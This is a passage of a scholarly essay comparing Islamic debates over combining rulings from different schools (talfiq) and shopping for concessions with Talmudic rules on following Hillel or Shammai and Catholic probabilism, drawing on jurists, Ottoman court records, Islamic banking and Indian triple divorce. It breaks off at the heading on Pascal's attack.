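People can combine rules from different schools in ordinary life without planning to. SeekersGuidance describes a man who washes in a way that only Shafi'i and Hanafi law accept. He then bleeds, which cancels his ablution under Hanafi but not Shafi'i law, and later touches his wife, which cancels it under Shafi'i but not Hanafi law. If he follows the Shafi'is on bleeding and the Hanafis on touch, he is relying on an ablution that neither school recognises.

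It is also hard to say what counts as one act. Ibn Ziyad, a Yemeni Shafi'i, objected only to mixing within a single rite, so a person could wash by one school's rules and pray by another's. Al-Hilwani (died 1890) extended the objection to anything that depends on the first act, as a prayer depends on the ablution before it and a divorce on a valid marriage. By his definition, the objection may well cover a man who washes as a Shafi'i and prays as a Hanafi. Al-Attar distinguished the parts of one ruling from separate questions, but this mostly restates the problem.

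Critics preferred an example with more at stake. Hanafi law lets a woman marry without a guardian but requires witnesses, while Maliki law requires a guardian but no witnesses for the contract. A couple who take the Hanafi rule on guardians and the Maliki rule on witnesses can marry with neither a guardian nor witnesses. Al-Saffarini, an eighteenth-century Hanbali, complained that a man could hand a woman money, call it a marriage payment and sleep with her, and nobody could object. Al-Isnawi, a fourteenth-century Shafi'i, thought a man should escape the fixed penalty for fornication if he left out only the guardian or only the witnesses, but should suffer it if he left out both.

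Defenders of combining answered that this was legally a defective contract rather than fornication, so the woman would keep her payment and the child would have a legal father, though a judge could punish the couple at his discretion. They thus conceded an important point, that the couple had done something forbidden.

The marriage shows why it can be dangerous to separate a school's rules from one another. A guardian and witnesses both make it harder to marry in secret, and each school kept one of these safeguards, but the couple removed both. This argument does not apply to the ablution. Wiping the whole head does not make up for a touch, so it is hard to see what the man has lost by taking one rule without the other.

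Al-Saffarini's other example is a humorous poem by Abu Nuwas, who was famous for his verses about wine. Abu Hanifa allowed *nabidh*, a fermented drink, and al-Shafi'i held that *nabidh* and wine are the same thing. The poet combines these views to conclude that he may drink wine, a conclusion both jurists rejected. Defenders of combining rulings replied that a poet is no authority, and that they did not allow combining to override a rule on which all jurists agreed.

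### Must one school approve the whole?

Most of the later jurists whom Jamaludin, Pauzi and colleagues studied rejected combining rulings from different schools, and several cited a consensus against it. Jamaludin and colleagues explain that by "consensus" these jurists meant that each school a person drew on would consider the result void, not that there was a recorded agreement of all scholars.

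Defenders were not convinced. Mar'i al-Karmi (died 1624), a Hanbali, held that no text forbids combining and that his opponents had only a fallible argument from reason. The Quran tells people to ask those who know, without requiring them to get every part of an act from the same scholar. Muhammad's companions disagreed about many things, and there are no reports that they warned questioners to observe all of one companion's conditions. Critics answered that the companions understood the duty to choose between conflicting opinions and didn't need to state it. That may be true, but a duty that nobody stated is weak evidence for a strict ban.

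Defenders also pointed out that the schools do not void each other's acts. Ahmad ibn Hanbal believed that cupping, a form of bloodletting, cancels the ablution. But when asked whether he would pray behind a man who had just been cupped, he asked in return whether he should refuse to pray behind Malik. Defenders reasoned that if a Hanbali can respect a Maliki's ablution, a Maliki can surely respect the ablution of someone who follows al-Shafi'i only on wiping the head. Critics replied that this tolerance applied only to people who met all the conditions of the school they followed.

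The main disagreement seems to be over whether a lay follower follows a school or individual rulings. If he follows a school, he must meet all of its conditions, but if he follows individual rulings, he must meet only the conditions attached to each one. The man in the ablution example has met the conditions of each ruling he follows.

Other critics compared combining to inventing a new opinion. Many theorists held that once jurists have divided between two positions, a later jurist may not introduce a third that contradicts what the two have in common. For example, some jurists give a dead man's grandfather the whole inheritance, and others make him share it with the dead man's siblings. Both give the grandfather something, so a later jurist may not give the siblings everything. But suppose one side always permits meat from an animal slaughtered without naming God, and the other always forbids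 it. A later jurist may permit the meat if the butcher forgot to say the name and forbid it if the butcher left it out on purpose, because the two positions share nothing that this ruling would contradict.

Al-Bihari (died 1707), an Indian Hanafi, defended combining on this basis. Shafi'is and Malikis agree that the man's prayer is void, but they disagree about both the head and the touch. Whether they have common ground depends on whether one compares their verdicts or their reasons.

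Al-Saffarini also appealed to the one-truth view, arguing that if only one school is right, a person who mixes two schools mixes truth with error. But nobody knows which school is right on which question, and no school need be right on all of them. If al-Shafi'i was right about wiping and Malik was right about touching, the man's prayer is valid before God and both schools are wrong to void it. Critics replied that a follower has to believe his own school correct. But many of them let him follow different schools on different questions, which he can hardly do while believing one school right about everything.

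Mar'i had a more practical worry, that a strict ban on combining rulings from different schools would void much ordinary worship and oblige people to repeat it. Untrained people seldom wash and pray exactly as any one school requires. He therefore allowed combinations that came about by chance, but condemned anyone who combined rulings to collect concessions.

Abu Yusuf, Abu Hanifa's leading student, gave defenders of choosing among rulings a precedent. After a Friday prayer, he learned that a dead mouse had been in the pool where he had bathed. Instead of praying again, he said he would take the view of "our brothers" in Medina, who held that a large enough body of water stays pure. Critics answered that Abu Yusuf was a master jurist who could weigh the evidence for himself. In the story, though, he weighs it only after learning that his own view would invalidate his prayer.

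Muhammad Sa'id al-Bani (died 1933) judged each combination of rulings by its effect. *Penggunaan Konsep Talfīq sebagai Salah Satu Kaedah Penyelesaian Hukum Syarak* (Jamaludin and Buang 2016) summarizes his position: he forbade any combination that undermined the foundations and purposes of the law and encouraged any that strengthened them. This test distinguishes the secret marriage from the careless ablution, which counting schools cannot do. But applying it requires deciding what the law's purposes are, and jurists disagree about that too.

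Jamaludin and Buang (2017) propose a sequence instead. Lay followers should first keep to their own school. If its rule causes hardship, they may adopt another school's ruling with all its conditions. Combining rulings from different schools is a last resort, reserved for qualified scholars and mainly for public needs such as finance, the pilgrimage or legislation.

### A spine with one missing vertebra

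The rabbis condemned people who picked from two authorities to be stricter, as well as those who did it to be more lenient. Under a rule in the Babylonian Talmud (Eruvin 6b), a person should follow either the House of Hillel or the House of Shammai, in both its leniencies and its stringencies. Hadran's *Eruvin 6* translates the description of someone who takes the leniencies of both Houses as "a wicked person". The passage applies a verse from Ecclesiastes to someone who takes the stringencies of both: "The fool walks in darkness." The next page, in Sefaria's translation, extends the rule to any two sages who disagree as the Houses did.

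Surprisingly, the passage lets people follow the House of Shammai even though it also says that the law always follows Hillel. The Talmud suggests that the choice dates from before the heavenly voice ruled for Hillel, or that it reflects the view of Rabbi Joshua, who paid no attention to heavenly voices.

The question came up because of an alley in the Babylonian town of Neharde'a. Jews may not carry things through a public street on the Sabbath, but they may carry in an alley if they mark off its ends in the right way. This alley was L-shaped and opened onto the street at both ends. Two leading rabbis, Rav and Samuel, disagreed about what it needed:

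- Rav held that an L-shaped alley counts as open at both ends, but that an open alley needs only a symbolic doorway.
- Samuel held that an open alley needs a real door, but that an L-shaped alley counts as closed at one end.

Neharde'a followed Rav's view of the alley's shape and Samuel's view of the doors, and so required doors there, though neither Rav nor Samuel would have. Muslim jurists would have recognised this as combining rulings, except that it made life harder rather than easier.

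One rabbi, Nahman bar Yitzhak, defended the town by saying it had followed Rav throughout, since Rav thought doors were unnecessary but did not teach this in public. Another, Sheizvi, said that taking two stringencies is foolish only when they contradict each other. How to classify a bent alley and how to close an open one are different questions, so a person can consistently be strict about both.

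Sheizvi's example of a real contradiction is a damaged spine. An intact human spine makes everything under the same roof ritually impure, while an incomplete one conveys impurity only when touched or carried. An animal with an incomplete spine counts as fatally injured, so Jews may not eat it. The House of Hillel considered a spine incomplete if it lacked one vertebra, and the House of Shammai only if it lacked two. According to Samuel, the Houses used the same measures for corpses and for animals. As OU Torah's *Siman* explains, the House of Shammai's larger measure is therefore strict about impurity and lenient about food.

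| One vertebra is missing | Human spine in a room | Animal's spine |
|---|---|---|
| House of Hillel: incomplete | Room stays pure (lenient) | Meat forbidden (strict) |
| House of Shammai: still whole | Room becomes impure (strict) | Meat permitted (lenient) |

A person who takes both leniencies says that a spine missing one vertebra is incomplete when he wants to use the room, and whole when he wants to eat the meat. A person who takes both stringencies reverses both answers. Newman (2013), in *Eruvin 2*, reports Rashi's explanation that the doubly strict man is a fool because he contradicts himself instead of following one line of reasoning. He gains nothing by it, so his fault cannot be leniency. The doubly lenient man contradicts himself too, but benefits from it, which is presumably why he gets the harsher name.

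The Talmud then tests Sheizvi's rule against Rabbi Akiva, who once picked a citron on the first day of the month of Shevat. The House of Shammai began the tithing year for trees on that day, and the House of Hillel began it on the fifteenth. The date decided whether one of the tithes went to the poor or had to be eaten in Jerusalem. Akiva set aside both kinds, which looks like taking two contradictory stringencies. The Talmud explains that he was following only the House of Hillel but could not remember which date it had given, so he covered both dates.

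A person can thus take precautions against two incompatible possibilities without believing both. But the man with the spine might also say that he avoids the room and the meat because he doesn't know which House is right. A Shafi'i who tries to avoid disagreement would probably praise him. The rabbis had less reason to praise him, because the law already followed Hillel, so the man had a ruling to act on.

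Readers also differ on how much consistency the passage requires. My Jewish Learning's *Eruvin 7* takes it to mean that the Houses had different values, and that whoever chooses one must follow it whether it is strict or lenient. This is close to al-Zarkashi's view that someone who moves to another school for an easier rule must also keep the conditions that come with it. Sheizvi requires only that people give one answer to any one question, and lets them follow different sages' stringencies on different questions. He says this only about stringencies, so it is unclear whether a person may also take unrelated leniencies from two sages.

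### The Fiqh Academy's conditions

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Exemption and its Ruling* contains the most detailed modern rules on choosing among rulings. The Academy, a council of jurists under what was then the Organization of the Islamic Conference, adopted the text as Resolution 70 (1/8) at a session in Brunei on 21–27 June 1993.

The resolution begins by distinguishing two kinds of relief. Revelation itself eases some duties for people with an excuse, as it does for travellers, and nobody disputes this. The concessions at issue are opinions of jurists who permit what other jurists forbid. The Academy does not allow people to take these from mere desire, but it accepts them on six conditions:

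1. Scholars recognise the opinion and have not called it aberrant.
2. The person needs it to avoid hardship, whether the need is public or private.
3. The person is able to make the choice, or relies on someone who is.
4. Taking it does not involve a forbidden kind of combining.
5. The person is not using it to reach an unlawful goal.
6. The person feels at ease in taking it.

For matters that affect the public, the Academy wants a group of competent and pious scholars to decide together.

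The Academy defines combining as following different jurists on connected parts of one matter in a way that none of them would accept. It forbids this in five cases: when a person does it merely from desire or breaches the conditions for concessions; when it overturns a court judgment; when it undoes an act the person has already performed on a jurist's authority; when it contradicts a consensus or what follows from one; and when it produces a result that no qualified jurist accepts.

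The Academy's last case is narrower than the definition. Suppose the man in the ablution example had wiped a quarter of his head, still relying on al-Shafi'i, and had then relied on Malik about the touch. Both jurists would consider his prayer void. But the Academy's last case would not apply, because Abu Hanifa, a qualified jurist, accepts wiping a quarter of the head and excuses the touch. He therefore approves the whole, even though the man never thought of following him.

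The rule against undoing a past act forbids a worse abuse, in which a person acts on one school's ruling and later uses another's to cancel what he did. Suppose a man relies on Hanafi law to marry a woman without a guardian. He later divorces her three times, so he may not remarry her until she has been married to someone else. He then learns that a marriage without a guardian is void in Shafi'i law, and argues that he was never married and so never divorced. Both schools' rulings are legitimate, but he cannot use the Shafi'i ruling to cancel the marriage because he lived as her husband under the Hanafi one.

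These conditions are much stricter than al-Attar's and much more lenient than al-Shatibi's. A Hanafi wife in real hardship can meet all of them if she asks a judge to search for her husband and then waits the four years. If she skipped the search, she would be claiming a release that the Malikis do not offer. The conditions are hard to enforce because the Academy does not say how much hardship is enough, and people can easily feel at ease with what they want.

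### Five tests of abuse

These arguments use five tests: a person's motive, the pattern of his choices, their consistency, his need, and the harm to other people.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Motive: did he choose the ruling because he wanted the result? | The person who asks muftis until one says yes | The person who has persuaded himself that the convenient ruling is right |
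| Pattern: does he end up with the lenient ruling every time? | The person who lives by the book of concessions | One serious abuse, such as the marriage with no guardian and no witnesses |
| Consistency: do his choices fit together? | The spine that is whole at dinner and incomplete in the house | The person who is lenient on unconnected questions |
| Need: would the other ruling cause him real hardship? | Borrowing for convenience | Hardship that he exaggerates or brought on himself |
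| Harm: does someone else pay for his choice? | The husband who denies that he was ever married | Any abuse in private worship |

The motive test can also lead a mufti to condemn people who have done nothing wrong, because almost everyone who asks for a concession wants it, including people with an excellent case. Al-Nawawi and Mar'i both relied on motive, but a mufti can only guess at it. The pattern test involves less guesswork but requires a record of the questions a person has asked. A mufti who hears one question from a woman does not know what she has asked his colleagues, so usually only she can see the pattern.

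Consistency is easier to check, but it covers two separate demands. Sheizvi wants a person to give the same answer to the same question, while the critics of combining want one school to accept the whole of an act. Each demand's main example of abuse satisfies the other demand. Sheizvi would not object to the man who wiped a little of his head and ignored a touch. Al-Shafi'i could be right about the first point and Malik about the second, so the man has not contradicted himself. The man who uses the room and eats the meat performs two separate acts, each approved by one of the Houses. Al-Attar let people follow different schools on separate matters, so he might well have allowed this.

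The tests of need and harm depend on facts that other people can sometimes observe, such as an empty house or a second husband. The two can also conflict, since a wife may badly need a release that will deprive an innocent husband of his marriage if he comes home. Neither test shows how to weigh her need against his loss.

Sheizvi's demand suggests also asking whether the person would accept the same ground if it went against him. Suppose a landowner claims the first right to buy the field next door, as Hanafi law allows. A year later he buys a field himself, and tells the new neighbour that under Maliki law neighbours have no such right. He has made only two choices, and each transaction satisfies a school. But his only reason for following the Hanafis in one case and the Malikis in the other is that he wanted both fields. This is norm-shopping, which means choosing a norm case by case for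 the result it allows, on no ground one would accept when it went the other way.

The check works well for buyers and sellers, who often change places, but badly for people who never do. For example, the wife of a missing man will never be a husband who comes home in the fifth year, so nobody can find out what she would have argued in his position.

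## Did people in fact shop for rulings, and what did they gain?

Jurists complained for centuries about people who hunted for lenient rulings, but did not count them. A few lawsuits from Mamluk Cairo show people choosing a judge for his doctrine. A historian would have to read court registers in bulk to find out whether families did this routinely, and Cairo's Ottoman-period registers are the best source.

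### A thousand cases from Cairo

The Ottomans preferred the Hanafi school and tried twice to give Cairo a single chief judge. *Shariʿa and Governance in Ottoman Egypt* (Atçıl and Markiewicz 2024) describes how Selim I dismissed the four chief judges in 1517 and reinstated them within months because of the uproar. A second attempt in 1522 contributed to a series of uprisings. After 1525 Istanbul did install one chief judge, but required him to appoint deputies from all four schools. Egyptians could therefore still pick a judge case by case, as they had under the Mamluks, and put together what Atçıl and Markiewicz call a "hybrid law".

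The historian Ahmed Fekry Ibrahim studied how people used the deputies in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. For *A Thousand and One Cases*, he surveyed 1,001 cases from the courts of al-Bab al-Ali, Misr al-Qadima and Bulaq. He found families from different social strata combining the rules of several schools, especially in marriages, divorces and endowments. Sometimes they used more than one school in a single case so that a couple would not have to separate permanently. Leading jurists attended many of these hearings.

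Ibrahim was arguing against historians who thought that nineteenth-century reformers had invented the combining of schools to modernise the law. His evidence against that view is strong, since even a handful of clear cases from before 1800 would be enough. It is weaker on how common the practice was. Neither his own summary nor Justin Parrott's review of his later book, *Pragmatism in Islamic Law* (2015), for the Middle East Librarians Association gives the number of cases of each type, or the share in which anyone crossed from one school to another. His 1,001 cases, from three courts over two centuries, are also a small sample, since one volume of an Ottoman register can hold thousands of entries, as Aykan and Ergene (2019) note in *Shari`a Courts in the Ottoman Empire Before the Tanzimat*.

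The registers also leave out much that a jurist would want to know. Scribes wrote summaries to a set formula, and Aykan and Ergene warn that historians have wrongly assumed that the courts were as orderly as their paperwork. An entry can show that a Hanbali deputy approved a contract, but it is much less likely to show whether the family sought him out or a clerk sent them, or what hardship they faced under another school's rule. Because concession-hunting is a habit and scribes entered cases roughly by date, a historian can detect it only by tracing one family through many volumes.

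Ibrahim's vocabulary makes this harder. According to Parrott, Ibrahim calls concession-hunting "simple" pragmatic eclecticism and combining rulings "complex" pragmatic eclecticism. These neutral labels help him compare periods, but they group a destitute wife with a man who dislikes washing, although most jurists would have judged the two very differently.

Ibrahim takes the presence of leading jurists as a sign that they accepted what they saw. They may have, but men of rank often attended court for other reasons. In the Anatolian town of Kastamonu, for example, influential people repeatedly served as witnesses. Ibrahim has better evidence from the jurists' own books. He finds that they grew more permissive about combining in these two centuries and cited what people did in court as a reason to permit it. If he is right, litigants changed the theory they were using.

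Judges may have had a financial reason to be helpful. Aykan and Ergene think fees probably made up most of an Ottoman judge's income, and a judge earned nothing from people he turned away. In late eighteenth-century Aleppo, judges took a tenth of the disputed sum from the winning party, which gave them a reason to encourage plaintiffs. Nobody has shown that fees influenced Cairo's deputies in this way, but four men offering different doctrines for a fee would have faced the same temptation.

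Most of the empire offered less choice. In Damascus and Aleppo, Shafi'i judges could hear only family disputes, and Diyarbakır had Shafi'i muftis but no Shafi'i court. It was illegal to take a case to the next district to find a better judge, though people may have done it anyway. Ibrahim's findings therefore apply to a city where the state provided the alternatives.

Other scholars have received Ibrahim's work well. Parrott thinks that Ibrahim effectively challenges the idea that the reformers' methods had no roots in the tradition, and notes that Ibrahim concedes they also broke with it. Atçıl and Markiewicz use his concept in their account of the Mamluk courts. His publisher, Syracuse University Press, prints even warmer praise from specialists on its website, though publishers choose which praise to print.

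Families' gains depended on the kind of case. A couple who avoided a final divorce kept their household together, and if both wanted this, it is hard to see who lost. Endowments, which controlled about 40 per cent of Egypt's land by the early sixteenth century, were different because their income was meant to support beneficiaries for generations. A trustee who found a judge willing to approve a sale or exchange could raise money at once, but later beneficiaries who would have depended on the property's income had no say.

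### How often is the easy answer available?

Melchert offers a way to estimate what people could have gained if they had shopped for rulings on every question. He randomly sampled 200 pages from al-Sha'rani's survey of disputes between the schools. On each page, he noted the first question on which al-Sha'rani describes exactly two positions, one lenient and one strict, and recorded which side each school's founder took. When al-Sha'rani reports a founder on both sides, Melchert counted half a ruling for each side.

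| School | Lenient rulings | Strict rulings | Lenient share as printed | Lenient share from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanbali | 70½ | 71½ | 50% | 50% |
| Maliki | 73 | 70 | 51% | 51% |
| Shafi'i | 76 | 67 | 53% | 53% |
| Hanafi | 88½ | 76 | 61% | 54% |

The Hanafi row contains an error, because 88½ lenient and 76 strict rulings make 54 per cent, not 61. The 76 is probably a misprint for 56, which would give 61 per cent and bring the Hanafi total close to the totals for the other three schools. Melchert concludes that the Hanafis deserve their reputation for leniency, though by a narrower margin than some people suppose, but this holds only if the 61 per cent is right. If a school were really lenient half the time, chance alone would produce 54 per cent or more in about one sample of this size in six, but 61 per cent or more in fewer than one in a hundred.

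Each founder is sometimes alone in being lenient and sometimes alone in being strict. Only Abu Hanifa excuses a bald pilgrim from passing a razor over his scalp, only Malik permits eating birds of prey, and only Ahmad ibn Hanbal lets one group after another hold the same prayer in one mosque. On the strict side, only Malik treats as invalid the Friday prayer of a man who stays at home within earshot of the mosque.

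A person who keeps to one school therefore gets a mixture of easy and hard rulings. Melchert does not work out what would happen to someone who picked rulings question by question, but his method allows an inference. Every question in his sample has a lenient answer, and usually at least one of the four founders gives it, so a determined shopper could get the lenient answer nearly every time. In one exception, all four founders require a worshipper to say "God is great" at every bow, and only two earlier authorities confine it to the start of the prayer. By shopping, a Hanbali would get a more lenient ruling on about half the questions and a Hanafi on about two in five.

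The count gives every rule equal weight, though some matter far more than others. The rule about the bald pilgrim's razor counts as much as a rule that ends a marriage, and most people never face most of these questions. Al-Sha'rani also assigned the labels himself. He wanted to show that all the schools were equally close to revelation, and he wrote a short section denying that the Hanafis were less careful than the others, so he may have made the schools look more alike than they were.

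Al-Sha'rani's observation about gifts also applies to sales and inheritance. A rule that is strict towards the seller is lenient towards the buyer, and different inheritance rules favour different heirs. Abu Hanifa lets a judge trade on his own account, which is convenient for the judge but may tempt him to favour people who give him good deals.

About half of the disputes in al-Sha'rani's survey concern worship, where a shopper may cheat God or himself but seldom takes anything from anyone else. The other half concern dealings between people, where the shopper's gain is often another person's loss. Part of the Hanbali's improvement on half the questions is therefore a loss to other people.

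### Three divorces at once

The Quran lets a man take his wife back after a first or second divorce, but a third divorce is final. Jurists recommended a single pronouncement followed by a waiting period, during which the husband could change his mind. But some men pronounce all three divorces in one sitting, often in anger, and regret it.

Most Indian Muslims are Hanafis, and if a husband pronounces divorce three times at once, a Hanafi mufti will tell the couple that their marriage is over. Borrowing from another school, as Indian Hanafis did for the wives of missing men, does not help. Sohaira Siddiqui explains in the Journal of Islamic Law (2021) that all four Sunni schools disapprove of the triple divorce but treat it as valid and final. The best-known jurists to disagree were Ibn Taymiyya and his student Ibn al-Qayyim in the fourteenth century, who denied that three pronouncements at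 once made a divorce final. In India the Ahl-i Hadith, a reform movement that follows none of the four schools, takes the same view and counts the three pronouncements as one. A Hanafi couple who want to stay together can therefore ask an Ahl-i Hadith mufti.

Questions put to Hanafi muftis afterwards show that some couples do this, but not how many. Hanafi critics accuse these couples of having no interest in Ahl-i Hadith teaching and adopting it just long enough to get the answer they want. This must be true of some of them, but it is less damaging than it sounds, because the couple may well be in real hardship and the opinion is no longer marginal. Egypt adopted it by statute in 1929, and most states that apply Islamic family law have since done the same or banned the practice outright. A strict Hanafi can still reply that a statute is not evidence of what God has ruled.

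Indian politicians made a different accusation, that many Muslim women suffered triple divorce. Siddiqui cites a survey by a research centre in Delhi, which questioned 20,671 Muslims before the Supreme Court's 2017 decision on the practice. They reported 311 divorces, only one of which was an oral triple divorce. But more than four in five respondents were men, who had reason not to mention the practice, and the figure excludes triple divorces by letter or telephone. The survey may also have missed couples who shopped for a ruling, since a husband and wife whose mufti had told them they were still married would be unlikely to report a divorce. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the practice was widespread.

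The wife usually has the most at stake. Under the Hanafi ruling, a woman who wants her husband back must first marry and sleep with another man, and some families arrange a brief marriage for this purpose. The lenient opinion spares her that. But if only the husband regrets the divorce, the same opinion returns her to a man she may have been glad to leave, so it suits the couple only if both of them asked for it. Al-Sha'rani made a similar point when he said that strictness about divorce is lenient towards whoever might marry the woman next.

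In 2019 Parliament made it a crime to pronounce a triple divorce. Siddiqui argues that the law gives women none of the further rights that many had campaigned for, and could leave them more vulnerable. It may also discourage couples from seeking any opinion, because a husband who asks a mufti whether his triple divorce counts admits to a crime. Under state law he is still married, but a devout Hanafi may not feel that this settles the matter.

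### Banks and the jurists they hire

Of the four founders, only al-Shafi'i allowed a sale called *ʿina*, and even he discouraged it. A customer buys goods from a lender for 110, to be paid in a year, and sells them straight back for 100 in cash. The lender has his goods back, and the customer has 100 now and owes 110 later. Melchert calls this an indirect way to lend money at interest, which Islamic law forbids. Islamic banks in Malaysia, where the Shafi'i school prevails, have used the sale widely for personal loans. Banks in the Gulf have generally avoided it.

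A board of jurists must approve an Islamic bank's products, and the bank normally appoints and pays the board's members. In organised *tawarruq*, a relative of *ʿina*, the bank sells the customer a commodity on credit and arranges for a third party to buy it from the customer for cash. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy ruled against this practice in 2009, but many banks went on offering it with the approval of their own boards. So it is well documented that banks choose their advisers and sell products that eminent jurists reject.

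Critics accuse banks of "fatwa shopping", or asking one jurist after another until one approves a product. This is hard to prove because the consultations are private and banks have no reason to publish refusals. The jurists who approve a product may also be sincere. Suppose one qualified jurist in five honestly believes that a certain loan is lawful. A bank that asks one jurist at random will get approval 20 per cent of the time. If it can ask up to ten, it will get approval 89 per cent of the time, even if every jurist answers honestly. A bank that knows the jurists' published views can pick one who already considers such loans lawful and ask only him.

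The harm falls mainly on customers. People who open an account to avoid interest rely on a board they did not choose, and few can judge its reasoning. If the stricter jurists are right, these customers have paid for something they did not get. Strict jurists also lose work, which over time may leave the boards more lenient than the profession as a whole.

Investors can also lose. In 2017 Dana Gas, an energy company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that $700 million of its own *sukuk*, certificates that work much like bonds, no longer complied with Islamic law. It stopped paying the investors, who had relied on jurists' approval when they bought the certificates. The company had raised the money under one reading of the law and then used another to avoid repaying it. Later that year a London court ruled that the company's promise to buy back the certificates was enforceable, and in 2018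 the company and its investors agreed on new terms.

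## What happened when Catholic moralists allowed any probable opinion?

In 1577 Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican who taught theology at Salamanca, wrote that a person may follow a probable opinion even when the opposite opinion is more probable. Theologians came to call this doctrine probabilism, and nearly all Catholic theologians accepted it by about 1640. By 1679 two popes had condemned 110 propositions in moral theology, many of them excuses that theologians had defended as probable. Al-Shatibi had predicted something similar in Granada two centuries before Medina, warning that people who may follow any jurist will do as they please.

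### Medina's rule

When authorities disagreed, earlier theologians had usually let people follow either the more probable opinion or the safer one, meaning the one with less risk of sin (Schuessler 2026, *Probabilitas*). The safer opinion was normally the stricter one. Medina also allowed people to follow an opinion that was neither more probable nor safer, as long as it was probable.

He called an opinion probable if wise men held it and very good arguments supported it. Later writers called support from arguments intrinsic probability and support from authorities extrinsic probability. Two opposite opinions could both be probable, and one could have stronger arguments without making the other unreasonable. Historians today often treat each other's explanations this way.

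The rule solved a problem that troubled confessors. Catholics held that it was a sin to do something while doubting whether it was a sin, because a person who does so is ready to do wrong. Someone who had heard contradictory advice could therefore be unable to act without sinning. Reinhardt's *How individual was conscience in the early modern period?* describes how Cardinal Cajetan, earlier in the sixteenth century, had distinguished knowing which opinion was true from knowing that one was allowed to act. A person could be sure he was allowed to act without knowing which opinion was true, but he needed a general principle to reach that certainty.

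Probabilists relied on the maxim that a doubtful law does not bind. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Probabilism* (1911) sets out their argument. A law obliges people only once the lawgiver has made it known. If competent theologians have solid reasons for thinking that no law forbids an act, the lawgiver has not made the prohibition known well enough to oblige anyone, so people are free to act. Probabilists added that people start out free, and that a law must be established before it can limit this freedom, much as a claimant must prove his title against the man who already holds the land.

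Critics saw a gap in the second step. If good authorities also say that the law forbids the act, then it is only probable that the lawgiver has failed to make it known, and whether such a law binds is the point in dispute. The argument is most convincing for rules that a legislator made and could have worded better, such as the rules of fasting. It is less convincing for killing or theft, which Catholics believed reason alone could recognise as wrong. Probabilists applied it to these acts too, arguing that God is not a harsher lawgiver than the Church.

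The practical case was stronger. A parish priest could seldom tell which of two respectable opinions was better supported, and his penitents certainly could not. Under Medina's rule neither had to, and a priest could absolve a penitent who had relied on a probable opinion the priest himself rejected. The rule also helped with questions that older books did not cover. Jesuits in Japan sent hard cases home to the theologian Gabriel Vázquez, and merchants asked about contracts unknown to the Church Fathers. Tutino argues in *Uncertainty in Post-Reformation Catholicism* (2018) that probabilism was central to how Catholic theologians coped with a larger and more varied world.

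### Five systems and one fast day

Suppose a merchant has to ride all day during Lent, when the Church requires him to fast. Most theologians say he must fast anyway, and they have the better arguments. Several respected theologians say a hard ride excuses him. Nobody else is affected, so the only question is whether he may eat.

Five rival systems answered questions of this kind. They differed in how much support the lenient opinion needed before someone could act on it.

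| System | Lenient opinion is stronger | About equal | Weaker but solid | Slight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutiorism | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Probabiliorism | May eat | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Equiprobabilism | May eat | May eat | Fast | Fast |
| Probabilism | May eat | May eat | May eat | Fast |
| Laxism | May eat | May eat | May eat | May eat |

The merchant's case belongs in the column for a weaker but solid opinion, so only a probabilist or a laxist would let him eat. A strict tutiorist (from the Latin for "safer") would require him to fast unless it was practically certain that the law excused him. A probabiliorist (from "more probable") would let him eat if the lenient theologians had the stronger case. An equiprobabilist would let him eat if the two sides were equally strong, or nearly so.

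Equiprobabilists also distinguished doubt about whether a law had begun from doubt about whether it had ended. Catholics could not eat meat on Fridays. If a man was unsure late on Thursday whether midnight had passed, equiprobabilists let him finish his beef, because the ban might not have begun. If he was equally unsure late on Friday, they required him to wait, because the ban had certainly begun and might not be over. Probabilists let him eat on both nights.

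Even probabilists did not let people use opposite opinions at the same time. The Catholic Encyclopedia gives the example of a priest who eats meat because Friday is probably over, and puts off Compline, the last prayer of the day, because Friday is probably not over. Whichever is true, he has broken one of his duties. The man in the Talmud has the same problem when he counts an animal's damaged spine as whole so he can eat the meat, but counts a corpse's damaged spine as incomplete so it doesn't spread impurity in his house. He breaks a rule whether the House of Hillel or the House of Shammai is right.

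Labelling the table's columns 70, 50, 30 and 5 per cent would be misleading, because theologians of Medina's time ranked opinions as more, less or equally probable and did not measure them. Two opposite opinions could both have strong support, since the support did not have to add up to a fixed total. Nobody had a common scale for comparing a good argument with the support of a famous theologian. Medina's followers let a merchant act on an opinion that a sensible and well-informed person could believe, even if he himself thought the opposite opinion more likely to be right. Saying that the opinion had a 30 per cent chance of being true would make him sound as if he were gambling on something he thought false.

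### From good reasons to a single book

The part of the definition that concerned authority made the doctrine looser. Medina seems to have assumed that an opinion held by wise men would also have good arguments behind it. Later probabilists argued that a learned man does not adopt an opinion without a good reason, so his holding it shows that a good reason exists, even if the person relying on him doesn't know what it is. Juan Caramuel, a Cistercian and one of the boldest probabilists, said that he *sees* the reason behind an intrinsically probable opinion and *hears* from a very learned man that there is one behind an extrinsically probable opinion.

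On this reasoning one scholar is enough. The Jesuit Thomas Sanchez argued that if a good and learned man's word can convince people that something happened in Rome, it should carry the same weight on a question of morals. The comparison is poor because a witness in Rome has seen something his listeners have not, while a moralist usually reasons from the same texts as his colleagues, who may have read them and disagreed.

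If one respected author can make an opinion probable, each new book can only add permissions. When a strict author argues that an act is sinful, a lenient author's opinion that it is allowed remains just as probable. The range of permitted acts therefore grows as more books are published, even if most authors are strict, and Catholic presses were printing great numbers of manuals for confessors. Collecting the lenient opinions from all of them would have produced something like the book of concessions that shocked the scholars at the caliph's court.

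Some authors knew that they were adding permissions. Antonino Diana, who collected thousands of cases, said he was giving one new opinion time to ripen. Étienne Bauny, a French Jesuit, held that the Church approved of any published opinion it had not objected to. Caramuel congratulated Diana on making many opinions probable that had not been probable before, and concluded that people who followed them no longer sinned, though they would have sinned earlier. Diana even treated papal decisions as opinions. Three popes had ruled that monks who had vowed to live on Lenten food were still bound by the vow if they became bishops. Diana replied that the popes' view was probable, and that the opposite view might be too.

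Theologians did try to limit which authors counted as authorities. The Jesuit Juan Azor listed classic authors whom readers could trust, in four generations from the eleventh century to the sixteenth. But these authors disagreed with one another, and he gave no way to choose between them. Anthony Terill, an English Jesuit who defended probabilism, complained that some writers put forward new opinions to get noticed. Giving every published author the power to make an act permissible encourages this.

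### Pascal's attack

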